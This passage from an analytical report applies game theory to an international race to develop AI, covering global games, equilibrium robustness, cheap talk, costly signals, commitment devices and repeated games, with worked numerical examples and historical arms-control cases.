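Even common p-belief may not be enough when states choose from a continuous scale instead of between two options. Morris and Shin imagine their generals in peacetime, meeting every weekend on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They want to be at the same spot, preferably the bar if it is dry and the restaurant if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is very occasionally wrong. To allow for a wrong forecast, each moves his dry-weather spot a little towards his wet-weather spot. Each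 then moves again to match the other, until the dry-weather and wet-weather spots are the same. However good the forecast, the generals end up ignoring the weather and always meeting in the same place. By analogy, if two governments each relied on their own measurements and cared mainly about matching the other, they might struggle to keep to a limit on computing power that tightened as AI looked more dangerous, though they could keep to a fixed limit.

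### Two slightly different readings of the danger

Governments can avoid an endless exchange of confirmations, but they cannot choose everything that shapes their beliefs. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found the same problem in a much more ordinary situation, a *global game*, where the players do not know exactly which game they are in because each observes the payoffs with a small error.

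Suppose that the value of racing depends on how dangerous the next AI systems are, which neither state knows exactly. Racing is worth 9 + x against a pausing rival and 1 + x against a racing one, while pausing is still worth 10 and −8 respectively. The running example has x = 0. If x is above 1, the danger is small and racing is better whatever the rival does, while pausing is always better if x is below −9. In between, the states are in a stag hunt with a tolerance of (1 − x) ÷ 10. At first, x could lie anywhere in a wide range, and each state's scientists then estimate it to within 0.001.

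A state whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. A rival with a higher estimate will race, so there is at least a 50% chance that the rival races. The state tolerates no chance of this, so it races. A state with a slightly lower estimate can work this out and faces nearly the same odds, so it races too. The same reasoning extends racing to lower and lower estimates until x = −4, where a state tolerates a 50% chance that its rival races. Pausing spreads upwards from −9 by the same reasoning and stops at the same point.

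Both states therefore race whenever x is clearly above −4, although a mutual pause would be an equilibrium for any x up to 1 if both knew x exactly. When x is 0, they race even though each state is certain that it is in a stag hunt, certain that its rival is certain, and so on for about 500 steps. Making their scientists ten times as accurate would not move the threshold from −4. It would help if both governments relied on one published estimate, even a less accurate one, because each would then know what the other had read.

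The outcome depends on whether pausing or racing is the better choice against a rival equally likely to do either. The equilibrium in which both sides make that better choice is *risk-dominant*. In the running example, pausing against such a rival is worth 1 and racing is worth 5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant.

In a global game, the two states' types are highly correlated because both are estimates of the same thing. Baliga and Sjöström note that this correlation can leave only one equilibrium, just as widely spread independent types can.

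### Which equilibrium can survive any small doubt

The electronic mail game and the global game each involve one particular pattern of doubt. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, considered all such patterns. They call an equilibrium *robust* if every game whose payoffs are almost certainly the same as the original's has an equilibrium in which the players behave in nearly the same way. This must hold regardless of who doubts what or how the doubts depend on one another.

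In a game with two players, two choices each and two stable equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is robust (leaving aside exact ties), meaning that no form of small doubt can remove it. Some forms of small doubt can remove the other equilibrium.

In the running example, the mutual pause is therefore fragile. It may well survive a 1% doubt, but this depends on how the doubt is structured. The pause would be robust if the levels of doubt the two states tolerate added up to more than 100%, as they would if each tolerated more than 50%. A state that tolerates 30% can have a robust pause with a rival that tolerates 80%, but not with one that tolerates 60%.

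The theorem sets a demanding standard for AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with evenly matched states and a winner who takes everything, the tolerance passes 50% when the harm from uncontrolled AI is about 2.9 times the value of a safe win if luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1), or about 1.2 times if it plays a larger one (σ = 0.2). These figures are again this report's own calculations. The standard is harder to meet with more states. If one racing rival is enough to inflict the full harm, a pause among six identical states is robust only if each tolerates a more than 83% chance that at least one other races.

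The proof, which Kajii and Morris (1995) set out at length in a working paper of the same title, depends on how quickly the probabilities along a chain of doubt must shrink. Suppose both states tolerate up to an 80% chance that the other races. A state will then race out of fear only if it thinks its rival is at least four times as likely to race as to pause. If the chain starts from a 1% chance of an undeterrable type, the next situation can have a probability of at most 0.25%, the one after that 0.06%, and so on. The whole chain covers at most 1.33% of cases, so the states can pause in all the others. With a tolerance of 60%, it can cover up to 3%. With a tolerance of 10%, each situation can be nine times as likely as the one before, so a chain that starts from even a tiny probability can grow until it covers every case.

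Robustness guarantees only that the pause remains an equilibrium, not that the states will choose it.

### Are the dangerous patterns too special?

Kajii and Morris show that their negative result depends on allowing very rich patterns of doubt. If the players' types are independent, any equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers its choice to any alternative survives small doubts, in line with Harsanyi's purification theorem. The danger here therefore comes from linked information, such as a message that one side sent and the other may not have received.

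The same holds if the number of possible situations has a fixed limit, since the pause then survives once the doubt is small enough. But how small it has to be depends on the tolerance, and at 10% a very short chain can end a pause. In this example, invented for illustration, inspectors sometimes obtain proof that A is conditional and pass it to B:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is undeterrable, and B has no proof about A | 1% |
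| A is conditional, but B has no proof of it | 8% |
| B has proof that A is conditional, but A does not know whether B has it | 70% |
| B has proof that A is conditional, and A knows that B has it | 21% |

If B has no proof, it puts the chance that A is undeterrable at 1 ÷ 9, or 11%, and races. If A is conditional and does not know whether B has proof, it puts the chance that B has none at 8 ÷ 78, just over 10%, and races. If B has proof, it knows that A is conditional but thinks there is a 77% chance (70 ÷ 91) that A is unsure and will race, so B races. If A knows that B has proof, it can foresee that B will race, so it races too. Neither side pauses, although B has proof that A is conditional 91% of the time.

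Real governments may not reason through hundreds of steps, and Rubinstein and others have argued that imperfectly rational players may behave as if they had common knowledge. This is a good reason to doubt that the electronic mail game describes anyone's behaviour after forty confirmations, but a weaker reason when the chain has three steps. Even if the chance of an undeterrable type were one in a million, a state with a tolerance of 10% would need only seven steps in the worst arrangement.

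Kajii and Morris also deny that limited reasoning must favour cooperation. They suggest a sensible rule for players who can't follow long chains of reasoning. If the payoffs are truly common knowledge, perhaps through a public announcement, the players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. If the payoffs are not common knowledge, and one action is part of an equilibrium whatever the fine details, they choose that action. In the running example, a government that followed this rule would race unless something had made the two states' aims public. Experiments would have to test whether people follow such a rule.

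A theorem published ten years later gives reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. A choice is *rationalizable* if a player could arrive at it by assuming only that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, and so on. In the running example, with a 1% doubt about A and no messages, both pausing and racing are rationalizable for a conditional state. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, showed that whenever a player has several rationalizable choices, a tiny change in its beliefs can make any one of them the only rational choice. The change can be confined to what the player thinks the other thinks it thinks, and so on, at a level too high for any analyst to observe. They conclude that a prediction is safe from small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable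 choice.

Even the forecast that states with a 10% tolerance will race is unsafe by this standard, although Kajii and Morris found mutual racing to be robust. The two results define a small departure from the assumed beliefs differently. Kajii and Morris require unusual cases to be rare, given odds that everybody accepts. Weinstein and Yildiz require only that a particular government's beliefs be close to the assumed ones, however unlikely it is that any government would hold them. Such a government could pause because of a long chain of reasoning that starts from a rival sure to pause.

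In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) objects that Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem requires dropping essentially every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, which in many settings makes it a needlessly severe test of robustness. For an AI race, the important question is whether governments think a state might pause even while its rival races. If they all took it for granted that no state would, mutual racing would always be an equilibrium. Doubt about beliefs could then rule out mutual restraint as an outcome, but not mutual racing.

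## What talks and costly signals can reveal

In the electronic mail game, two computers exchanged truthful messages automatically, but governments choose what to tell each other and can lie. Game theorists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send and binds nobody. Private diplomatic assurances are cheap talk. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an arms control treaty is also cheap talk if no authority exists to enforce it.

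### Aumann's objection

If two people want to meet and don't mind where, neither has reason to doubt the other's suggestion of a place. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that players in a stag hunt do have reason to doubt each other's promises. Charness (2000) reproduces his example in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. With the choices renamed to fit an AI race, each player gets 9 if both pause and 7 if both race. A player who races alone gets 8, and one who pauses alone gets 0. The tolerance is 1 ÷ (1 + 7), or 12.5%, close to the 10% of the running example.

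Suppose one player promises to pause. Whether she means it or secretly plans to race, she wants the other player to pause, because that raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she pauses and from 7 to 8 if she races. She would make the same promise in both cases, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to pause "conveys no information about what the players will do".

The objection also applies when states' types are hidden. In the running example, a conditional state that pauses gets 10 if its rival pauses and −8 if its rival races. The corresponding payoffs are 9 and 1 for a conditional state that races, and 12 and 1 for an undeterrable state. They all do better when the rival pauses, so they all have a reason to promise a pause.

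Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory had given weight to whether an equilibrium was better for everyone. According to Charness, Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to choose between equilibria by risk dominance alone, which selects mutual racing in the running example.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would work anyway. A promise to pause in a stag hunt is *self-committing*, which means that if the other player believes it, the speaker does best to keep it. Farrell also thought the timing of the speaker's decision mattered. If she has already decided to race, Aumann's criticism is compelling, but if she will decide after speaking, she may expect the other player to believe her, which gives her a reason to pause. By this reasoning, a government's promise to pause deserves less trust if the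 government already has a secret programme under way.

Charness tested these ideas with 252 people at a university in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message saying what she intended to do, and then both chose. In stag hunts with payoffs like Aumann's, 95% of messages announced the cooperative choice, and 86% of the time the pair reached the outcome best for both. Without messages, pairs reached it 13% to 21% of the time, depending on the payoffs. When the sender had to choose before writing her message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of messages promised cooperation, but only 12% of those senders cooperated. An earlier experiment by other researchers, in which both players sent messages, found a much smaller effect in a stag hunt of Aumann's kind.

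The players in these experiments knew each other's money payoffs, so they needed talk only to agree on which equilibrium to play. Governments in an AI race would also try to learn whether their rival was undeterrable, which an undeterrable rival would have strong reason to hide.

### Why some states would choose to sound tough

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can carry information even when every type wants its rival to hold back, because some types also care a great deal about knowing what the rival will do.

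In Baliga and Sjöström's model, states simultaneously send either a mild message (Dove) or a tough one (Hawk), then choose whether to race. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk cannot work by having tough states send Hawk and mild states send Dove. Hawk would reveal that the sender was inclined to race, so its rival would race in self-defence. Tough states would then rather send Dove, unless Dove also failed to prevent a race. If states do split this way, and the multiplier condition for a complete chain of fear holds, every type races whatever the messages were.

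The arrangement that does work has three groups. Very tough states, including all undeterrable ones, have the lowest cost of racing. Fairly tough states have a slightly higher cost, and normal states, the great majority, have the highest. Very tough and normal states both send the mild message, while fairly tough states send the tough one. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

- If both messages are mild, normal states pause and very tough states race.
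- If both are tough, both states pause. Each now knows that the other is not undeterrable.
- If one is mild and the other tough, both states race.

An example shows why no type wants to depart from this. The numbers are this report's own, calculated from Baliga and Sjöström's equations for a case used earlier. The cost of racing is spread evenly from 0 to 90, the value of a lead is 1, and a side that pauses while its rival races loses 100. About 1.1% of types are undeterrable, and without talks every type races.

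| Group | Cost of racing | Tolerance | Share of types | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 17.9 | below 17.0% | 19.8% | mild |
| Fairly tough | 17.9 to 21.7 | 17.0% to 20.9% | 4.3% | tough |
| Normal | above 21.7 | above 20.9% | 75.9% | mild |

A very tough state expects to race, so it wants to send the message that makes its rival most likely to pause. Its rival pauses 76% of the time after a mild message and only 4% of the time after a tough one. A normal state with a cost of 60 expects to lose 22.4 if it sends the mild message and pauses when it hears one back. If it sent the tough message, it would end up racing nearly every rival and would expect to lose 57.4.

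A fairly tough state with a cost of 20 does slightly better by sending the tough message than the mild one. The tough message lets it match its rival every time, pausing with other fairly tough states and racing with everyone else, and it expects to lose 19.15. If it sends the mild message and then pauses, it takes a gamble that it likes less than normal states do, and it expects to lose 20.69. If it sends the mild message and then races, it gives up any chance of a mutual pause and expects to lose 19.24.

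The chain of fear stops because the fairly tough states have identified themselves by sending the tough message. After two mild messages, each state puts the chance that the other is very tough, and will race, at 19.8 ÷ (19.8 + 75.9), or 20.7%. If the fairly tough states had sent the mild message too, that risk alone would have led almost all of them to race, and their racing would have alarmed the next states along. Every normal state has a tolerance of at least 20.9%, so all of them pause.

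Both states pause in 58% of pairings, compared with none before. In another 30%, a normal state pauses while a very tough one races, and in the remaining 12% both race. Every type expects to do better than without talks, including the normal states that sometimes lose 100.

### How rare is rare enough

Baliga and Sjöström's main theorem says that if undeterrable types are rare enough, this kind of talk makes pausing almost certain. A model that predicted a certain arms race thus predicts almost none once the states can speak to each other. In the example, the improvement comes slowly:

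| Undeterrable types | Very tough types | Both states pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 19.8% | 58% |
| 0.11% | 8.5% | 82% |
| 0.011% | 3.0% | 93% |

Even when only one type in 9,000 is undeterrable, 3% of types are very tough. Most of these tough types would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone, but they race because they have low tolerances and cannot rule out meeting one another. Talks of this kind would make a pause nearly safe only if the probability of an undeterrable rival were extremely small, at least when costs are spread this widely.

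The arrangement is also fragile. If both governments put the chance of a very tough rival after two mild messages at 21% instead of 20.7%, the most nervous normal states would race, and the chain would start again and run until every state that had sent the mild message raced. Governments would have to agree on the distribution of types with a precision that nobody has about real rivals.

In this equilibrium, a tough message proves that the sender is not undeterrable. A government that heard a rival speak warmly of AI safety would learn almost nothing, because a mild message raises the probability that the rival is undeterrable only from 1.11% to 1.16%. Cheap talk cannot fix this weakness. Baliga and Sjöström show that if talks keep a race from being certain, undeterrable types must sometimes race against a state that has paused. Preventing that would require an undeterrable state to reveal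 its type, which it has no reason to do.

The states might also fail to use the arrangement. They can always ignore what is said, and then all types race as before. There is also a second informative equilibrium, in which about half of all types send the tough message. It leads to a mutual pause only about half the time, even if undeterrable types are vanishingly rare. Talk also cannot help when the danger comes from something other than hidden preferences. If states fear attack because of faulty warning systems, as in Schelling's model, talking does not make those systems more reliable. Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma either, so the result is of little use for AI if most governments expect a small lead to be decisive.

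### Sincere and insincere doves

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three groups with past negotiations. In 1912 Britain tried to avoid a Dreadnought battleship race with Germany. Churchill hoped that frank conversation could break what he called "the chain of blind causation", and he proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Germany took a tough line and the race went on. Baliga and Sjöström describe Britain as a sincere dove, ready to build only if Germany did not appear conciliatory. Their model also predicts a race when one side sends a mild message and the other a tough one.

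Britain tried again in 1935, and this time Germany seemed willing. A naval accord limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. The British knew that Hitler's real strength was hard to assess, but they thought trusting him was worth the risk, as normal states in the model do. Hitler was an insincere dove, who signed treaties he did not intend to respect. In 1940 Goebbels boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it had passed through the "risky zone" and was better armed than they were.

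The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. The United States under Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", is an example of a state that talks tough. Reagan later reached successful arms control agreements, once he was convinced that the Soviet Union would not take advantage of the United States.

The German cases of 1912 and 1935 are the most useful for a government weighing a rival's promise to pause AI development, because the friendlier of the two German replies came before the more dangerous policy. But the cases show only that governments have used each tactic. Baliga and Sjöström assigned the labels after the outcomes were known, and Britain could not have checked them in 1935.

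### First steps that an aggressor would not take

If words are hard to trust, a government can do something that would be a greater sacrifice for an aggressive state than for a peaceful one. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Kydd's two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes describe, shows how this works. In the second round, a peaceful state has the payoffs given earlier, from 2 for mutual cooperation down to −1 for being betrayed. A hostile state instead gets 2 for betraying its rival and only 1 for mutual cooperation. First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by a stake.

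Suppose there is a 20% chance that the other state is peaceful, and the first-round stake is 0.5. If peaceful states cooperate at first and hostile ones refuse, cooperating is worth 0.2 to a peaceful state and refusing 0.1. For a hostile state, cooperating is worth 0.1 and refusing 0.2. A hostile state could cooperate now to betray its rival later, but the rival would probably be hostile too, and the state would suffer for cooperating. If the rival were peaceful, the state would miss the chance to exploit it at once. The two types therefore behave differently, and two peaceful states recognise each other.

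The stake must be the right size, which by this report's calculation is between 0.4 and 0.67 when trust is 20%. If it is lower, hostile states copy the gesture and wait for the larger prize, and if it is higher, peaceful states are too frightened to make the gesture. In Kydd's model, states always have a suitable stake available, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as he put it in a 2005 book, though offensive realists doubt that such a stake exists.

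That conclusion depends on his payoffs. In his second round, a hostile state gains as much from deceiving its rival as a peaceful state gains from cooperation, 2 in each case. In the running example, compared with a mutual race, an undeterrable state gains 11 by racing alone, while a conditional state gains 9 from a mutual pause. With these payoffs, the same calculation gives no workable stake for the first step if trust is below about 38%. If trust is 80%, the level at which a single decision to pause failed, the first step would have to matter at least 2.6 times as much as the decision that follows it. A small opening gesture, such as a brief halt to one training run, would not separate the types, because an undeterrable state would make it too.

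When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, players identified peaceful partners best at intermediate stakes, as he predicted. But they cooperated less than the model implied, and low initial trust made reassurance harder.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article that *Demonstrating Restraint* summarises. A state incurs *sunk costs* at once, whatever it does later, and *ties its hands* by arranging to incur a cost only if it goes back on its word. Mobilising troops does some of each, because it costs money immediately and changes what a later war would be worth. A leader who makes a public pledge ties his hands if voters or foreign governments would punish him for breaking it.

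Fearon modelled how a state that makes threats can show that it will fight. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest adapt his model to ask how a state could show that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI. They use the United States as their example and worry that a frightened rival might start a preventive war before the US gains that advantage.

The game has two states. A is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, and B may attack first.

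1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which, while B knows only the odds. A then chooses a signal of some size.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends and each side loses the cost of war.
3. If B has held back, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate B.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side loses 5 in a war, B loses 100 if A dominates it, and dominating B is worth 50 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If there is neither war nor domination, both get 0. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is above 5%.

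Sunk costs cannot solve B's problem. A restrained A would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war, but an aggressive A would give up as much as 55, because peace now also brings it the 50 from domination later. An aggressive state, which Kydd calls untrustworthy, would bear any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so B learns nothing from seeing A bear one. The same is true of costs that a state commits to bear later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base.

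Tied hands can work, though in the basic game they do not reveal A's type either. Suppose A makes a promise and would lose 60 by breaking it. A restrained A has no wish to break it. An aggressive A still values dominance at 50, but would lose 10 overall by breaking the promise (50 − 60). Both types make the promise and keep it, so B has no reason to attack. This requires the loss from breaking the promise to be at least as large as the value of dominance.

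Patell and Guest find that a promise can separate aggressive states from others only if an aggressive state sees leaving its advantage unused as at least as bad as war, perhaps because its rival might catch up. The penalty for breaking the promise must also be at least the gain from dominance plus the loss from war, or 55 in the example. An aggressive state then prefers to refuse the promise and accept war at once.

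### How large the penalty must be

It is hard to find a big enough penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Foreign governments punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need to deal with them. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger.

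One option is for a state to deposit something valuable outside its control and get it back only if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement needs no return date that an aggressive state could simply wait for. But a deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from dominance may be too large for any government to accept. A dominant state might also take the deposit back by force, though the holder could try to destroy it as soon as an attack on the rival began.

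They also consider legal changes, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces would fight for more than a week, and an attack with AI-derived weapons might be shorter or involve no soldiers. They doubt that any one near-term measure would be enough, but hope that several together might reassure a rival that is only partly worried.

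Their game models how a state would use an advantage, not whether it would pause, but the two are connected. If a rival's promise not to dominate halved a state's loss from pausing while the rival raced, from 9 to 4.5, the tolerance in the running example would rise from 10% to 18%.

A promise to pause could also carry a penalty for breaking it, and by this text's calculation a modest one would be enough. In the running example, an undeterrable state gets 12 for racing alone and 10 for a mutual pause. A penalty of 2.5 for racing against a paused rival would reduce the 12 to 9.5 and make the state conditional, though with a tolerance of only about 5%. Other states would get 6.5 for racing alone, and their tolerance would rise from 10% to 28%. The penalty can be small because it only has to outweigh the extra 2 that an undeterrable state gains by racing alone, not the whole value of dominance.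 However, others would have to detect the breach and impose the penalty before the racing state's lead made it too strong to punish. The next section considers how far inspection could give them that time.

### When the state that promised changes its mind

An honest signal can still mislead, because the government that sent it may not be the one that acts on it. Jervis made this point about leaders who cannot bind their successors. Patell and Guest call it the *type shift* problem and think it may be especially serious in an AI race, since no official has ever held the power that a decisive strategic advantage would give. A rival might expect even people who are restrained now to become less so as they neared dominance.

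Let p be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive between its promise and its advantage. B expects to lose p × 100 if it holds back and 5 if it attacks, so it holds back only if p is at most 5 ÷ 100, or 5%. In general, the limit is the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If the chance of a shift is 1% each year, p would pass this limit in the sixth year, even though B had no doubt about A's intentions at the start.

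The limit is too strict as Patell and Guest state it. They apply it to the equilibrium in which both types make a promise and keep it, which exists only because the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of dominance. A restrained state that turned aggressive would face the same penalty. If the penalty were 60 and dominance were worth 50 to the state's new leader, he would keep the promise too. He would break it only if dominance were worth more than 60 to him. The 5% limit therefore applies to the chance of a leader who values dominance more than the penalty, which may be much smaller than the chance of an aggressive leader.

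Their calculation also begins with B certain that a state which promises is restrained. That is true only if aggressive states refuse to promise, in which case the 5% limit can hold exactly as stated. Suppose that dominance is worth 50, the penalty for breaking a promise is 57, war is worth −5, and leaving the advantage unused is worth −10 to an aggressive state. An aggressive state would rather have war now, at −5, than promise and then dominate, at −7, or promise and hold back, at −10. So only restrained states promise. If one of them later turns aggressive, war at −5 is no longer available, and it breaks its promise because −7 is better than −10. The promise screens out states that are already aggressive, but the penalty is too small to restrain one that becomes aggressive later.

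The possibility of a type shift adds to a government's doubts about trusting a paused rival. Even if talks or signals proved that the rival was conditional, an undeterrable successor could still take over. Patell and Guest offer two reasons for hope. Continuing diplomacy can renew reassurances and reveal a change of aims, and a promise may need to last only until the rival catches up or the strategic situation changes in some other way.

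### Revealing a secret only to someone who reveals theirs

A state might prove its type instead of signalling it. In many situations, the possibility of proof is enough to make every state reveal its type. The states with the most reassuring facts reveal them, which makes silence look suspicious. The next most reassuring states then reveal theirs, and so on until every state has. Game theorists call this *unravelling*.

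*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country's ability to prove its strength does not prevent war. Two countries are close to war over territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army or a weak one, and offers it a division of the land. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong second country fights. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which lies in one of two places. The first country would not attack on a guess, because attacking the wrong place would lose it more than attacking the right one would gain, but it would attack if it knew the place. So the second country refuses inspection, and the war happens.

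An AI race could easily produce the same problem. A government that opened its data centres to show that it had paused might also show a rival where they were vulnerable or how its best systems worked.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player hands over its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that responds to the other player's device. The device discloses its owner's secret and carries out the agreed action only if the other device will do the same. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other player. In the example, the second country could prove its strength to an opponent whose device had already ruled out a sneak attack.

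They prove that such devices can support any outcome the players could reach together, as long as every type gets at least what it could expect under the others' harshest punishment. This includes every outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off.

In the running example, the theorem applies even to undeterrable states. An undeterrable state gets 10 from a mutual pause and 12 from racing alone. But if it refused to commit itself, its rival's device would race, so it could get at most 1. It too would therefore choose a device that pauses. A state would refuse to commit itself only if it preferred a mutual race to a mutual pause, and no type in the example does.

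The requirements are severe. Disclosures must be impossible to fake, and each player must be able to make binding conditional commitments. Each must also be able to read the other's commitment device and be sure that it controls what the other does. Programs that check each other could do so forever, so DiGiovanni and Clifton give theirs a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which makes them slightly exploitable. A program's code might also reveal the secrets it was meant to protect. One remedy they propose is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other completely. If a copy tried to pass on something that the other side had refused to disclose, the environment would delete everything inside it.

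DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency or the ability to make commitments that their result assumes. A government can announce that it will pause if its rival does, but it cannot let the rival read its future decisions the way one program can read another's code, and a later government can repeal the policy.

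## Repeated dealings and inspection

Governments can watch what a rival does and change course in response, even though they cannot know its future decisions. A state that expects its rival to respond to a breach may choose not to break a pause. Repeated dealings and inspection both rely on that expectation, and both fail if the first breach decides the race.

### The trouble with a last round

Two undeterrable states with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (10 for a mutual pause, 12 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and −8 for pausing alone) both race if they choose only once. If they choose again every year with no end in sight, each can plan to pause until the other races and then race for good. A state that breaks the pause gets 12 instead of 10 this year, but 1 instead of 10 in every later year. Keeping the pause is better as long as the state gives each year at least about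 18% as much weight as the year before. Such a state is undeterrable only in a single encounter, and a long enough future can deter it.

The plan fails if both states know they will choose exactly 100 times. Neither can threaten later punishment in the last round, so both race. Since both will race in the 100th round whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by racing in the 99th, and the same applies to the 98th. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, extends to the first round, so the states never pause. It doesn't apply to two states that are known to be conditional, because a mutual pause is an equilibrium of the stag hunt even in the last round.

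### A small chance of a reciprocator

In experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people commonly cooperate for a while even when the number of rounds is fixed. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can make this rational. In their model, A is almost certainly an ordinary prisoner's dilemma player, but B sees a small chance that A can only play *tit for tat*, pausing in the first round and then copying B's previous move. They proved that the number of rounds in which anybody races has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on how likely the tit-for-tat type is, but not on the length of the game.

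We measure payoffs relative to a mutual race. With the numbers above, a mutual pause is worth 9 more per round, racing alone 11 more, and pausing while the rival races 9 less.

1. If an ordinary A ever races when tit for tat would have paused, it gives itself away. Backward induction then applies, and both sides race until the end. A gains at most 11 from the breach.
2. B can pause until A races and then race for good. If A is the tit-for-tat type, B gains 9 in every remaining round. If A is ordinary, B loses at most 9, and only once. With a 5% chance of tit for tat, the plan is worthwhile once more than about 20 rounds remain, and it becomes more valuable with every further round.
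3. An ordinary A can imitate tit for tat. Its total payoff then stays within 20 of B's, because each betrayal by one side is answered in the next round. If enough rounds remain, imitation is worth more than the 11 from a breach, so an ordinary A also copies whatever B does.

For these payoffs and a 5% chance of tit for tat, their formula implies that nobody races while more than 132 rounds remain, if we leave out equilibria in which both players do worse than in another equilibrium. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both would pause in at least the first 868. With a 1% chance, the formula does not rule out racing in the last 648 rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that these limits are higher than necessary. In an example where A is certain to play tit for tat, the formula allows for racing in the last ten rounds, although B should race only in the last one.

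A rare type therefore has the opposite effect here from its effect in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a few undeterrable states frighten conditional ones into racing. Even if no reciprocator exists, the possibility of a few leads ordinary players to pause, because they benefit from imitating one.

Even if B knows that A is ordinary, A will still play tit for tat in the hope of deceiving B, as long as A is not sure that B knows. B will pretend to be deceived because it also gains from the pause. The result holds for longer chains of uncertainty about what the other side knows, provided A's type isn't common knowledge. A lack of common knowledge can therefore sustain a pause here, although it ended the pause in the electronic mail game.

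A government that can only copy its rival is unrealistic, so Kreps and colleagues also studied a more natural doubt. Each player sees a small chance that the other is what this report calls a conditional type, one that truly prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. There is then an equilibrium in which both pause until the last few rounds, and in which any breach convinces the other side that the player who broke the pause was never conditional. But if everyone knows that one of the two is an ordinary player, both race in every round. Even with doubt on both sides, racing in every round remains an equilibrium, because each pauses only if it expects the other to.

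Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in a laboratory and concluded that it seemed to predict behaviour well.

### An arms race with no last round

In *Arms Races and War*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Copenhagen, Balsgaard (2016) studies two states that play Baliga and Sjöström's game in every period, forever. As before, c is a state's cost of racing, μ is the value of a lead, and d is the harm from pausing while the rival races. Each state's cost is private and stays the same throughout. Balsgaard spreads the costs evenly from 0 to 1 and sets d below 1, so some types are cautious, unlike in the original model. Each state gives the next period a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the current one.

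Balsgaard proves that the following plan is an equilibrium if μ is less than d and δ is above one half:

- In the first period, only states with a cost of at most c\* race.
- If both states paused, they go on pausing for good.
- If either raced, every state except the cautious ones races for good.

The threshold c\* is the smaller solution of

δc² − [1 − (1 − δ)(d − μ)] × c + (1 − δd) × μ = 0.

It is always below μ, so all conditional states and some undeterrable ones pause. In a single play, every undeterrable state races, along with some frightened conditional states.

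Repeated choice can greatly reduce racing. If μ is 0.1 and d is 0.9, then 10% of types are undeterrable, 80% are conditional and 10% are cautious. By Balsgaard's formulas, half of all types race if the states choose only once, but only about 2% race if they choose repeatedly and δ is 0.9. A state that races first leads for one period and then faces a permanent arms race unless its rival is cautious, so the fear of setting off a race outweighs the fear of being left behind.

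Cautious types, who never retaliate, reassure their rivals in a single encounter but tempt them in a repeated one:

| Cautious types | Types that race in a single play | Types that race in the first period of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 20% | 5.1% |

Balsgaard concludes that a state forgoing nuclear weapons should say that it would reconsider if others began to build them. For AI, this would count against a government promising to pause whatever its rivals do. But even with 40% cautious types, far fewer states race when the game is repeated than when it is played once, so how long the relationship lasts matters much more than how many states are cautious.

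Uncertainty sometimes helps in this model too. An undeterrable state would race against a cautious rival if it knew that the rival would never retaliate, but it often pauses because it doesn't know this.

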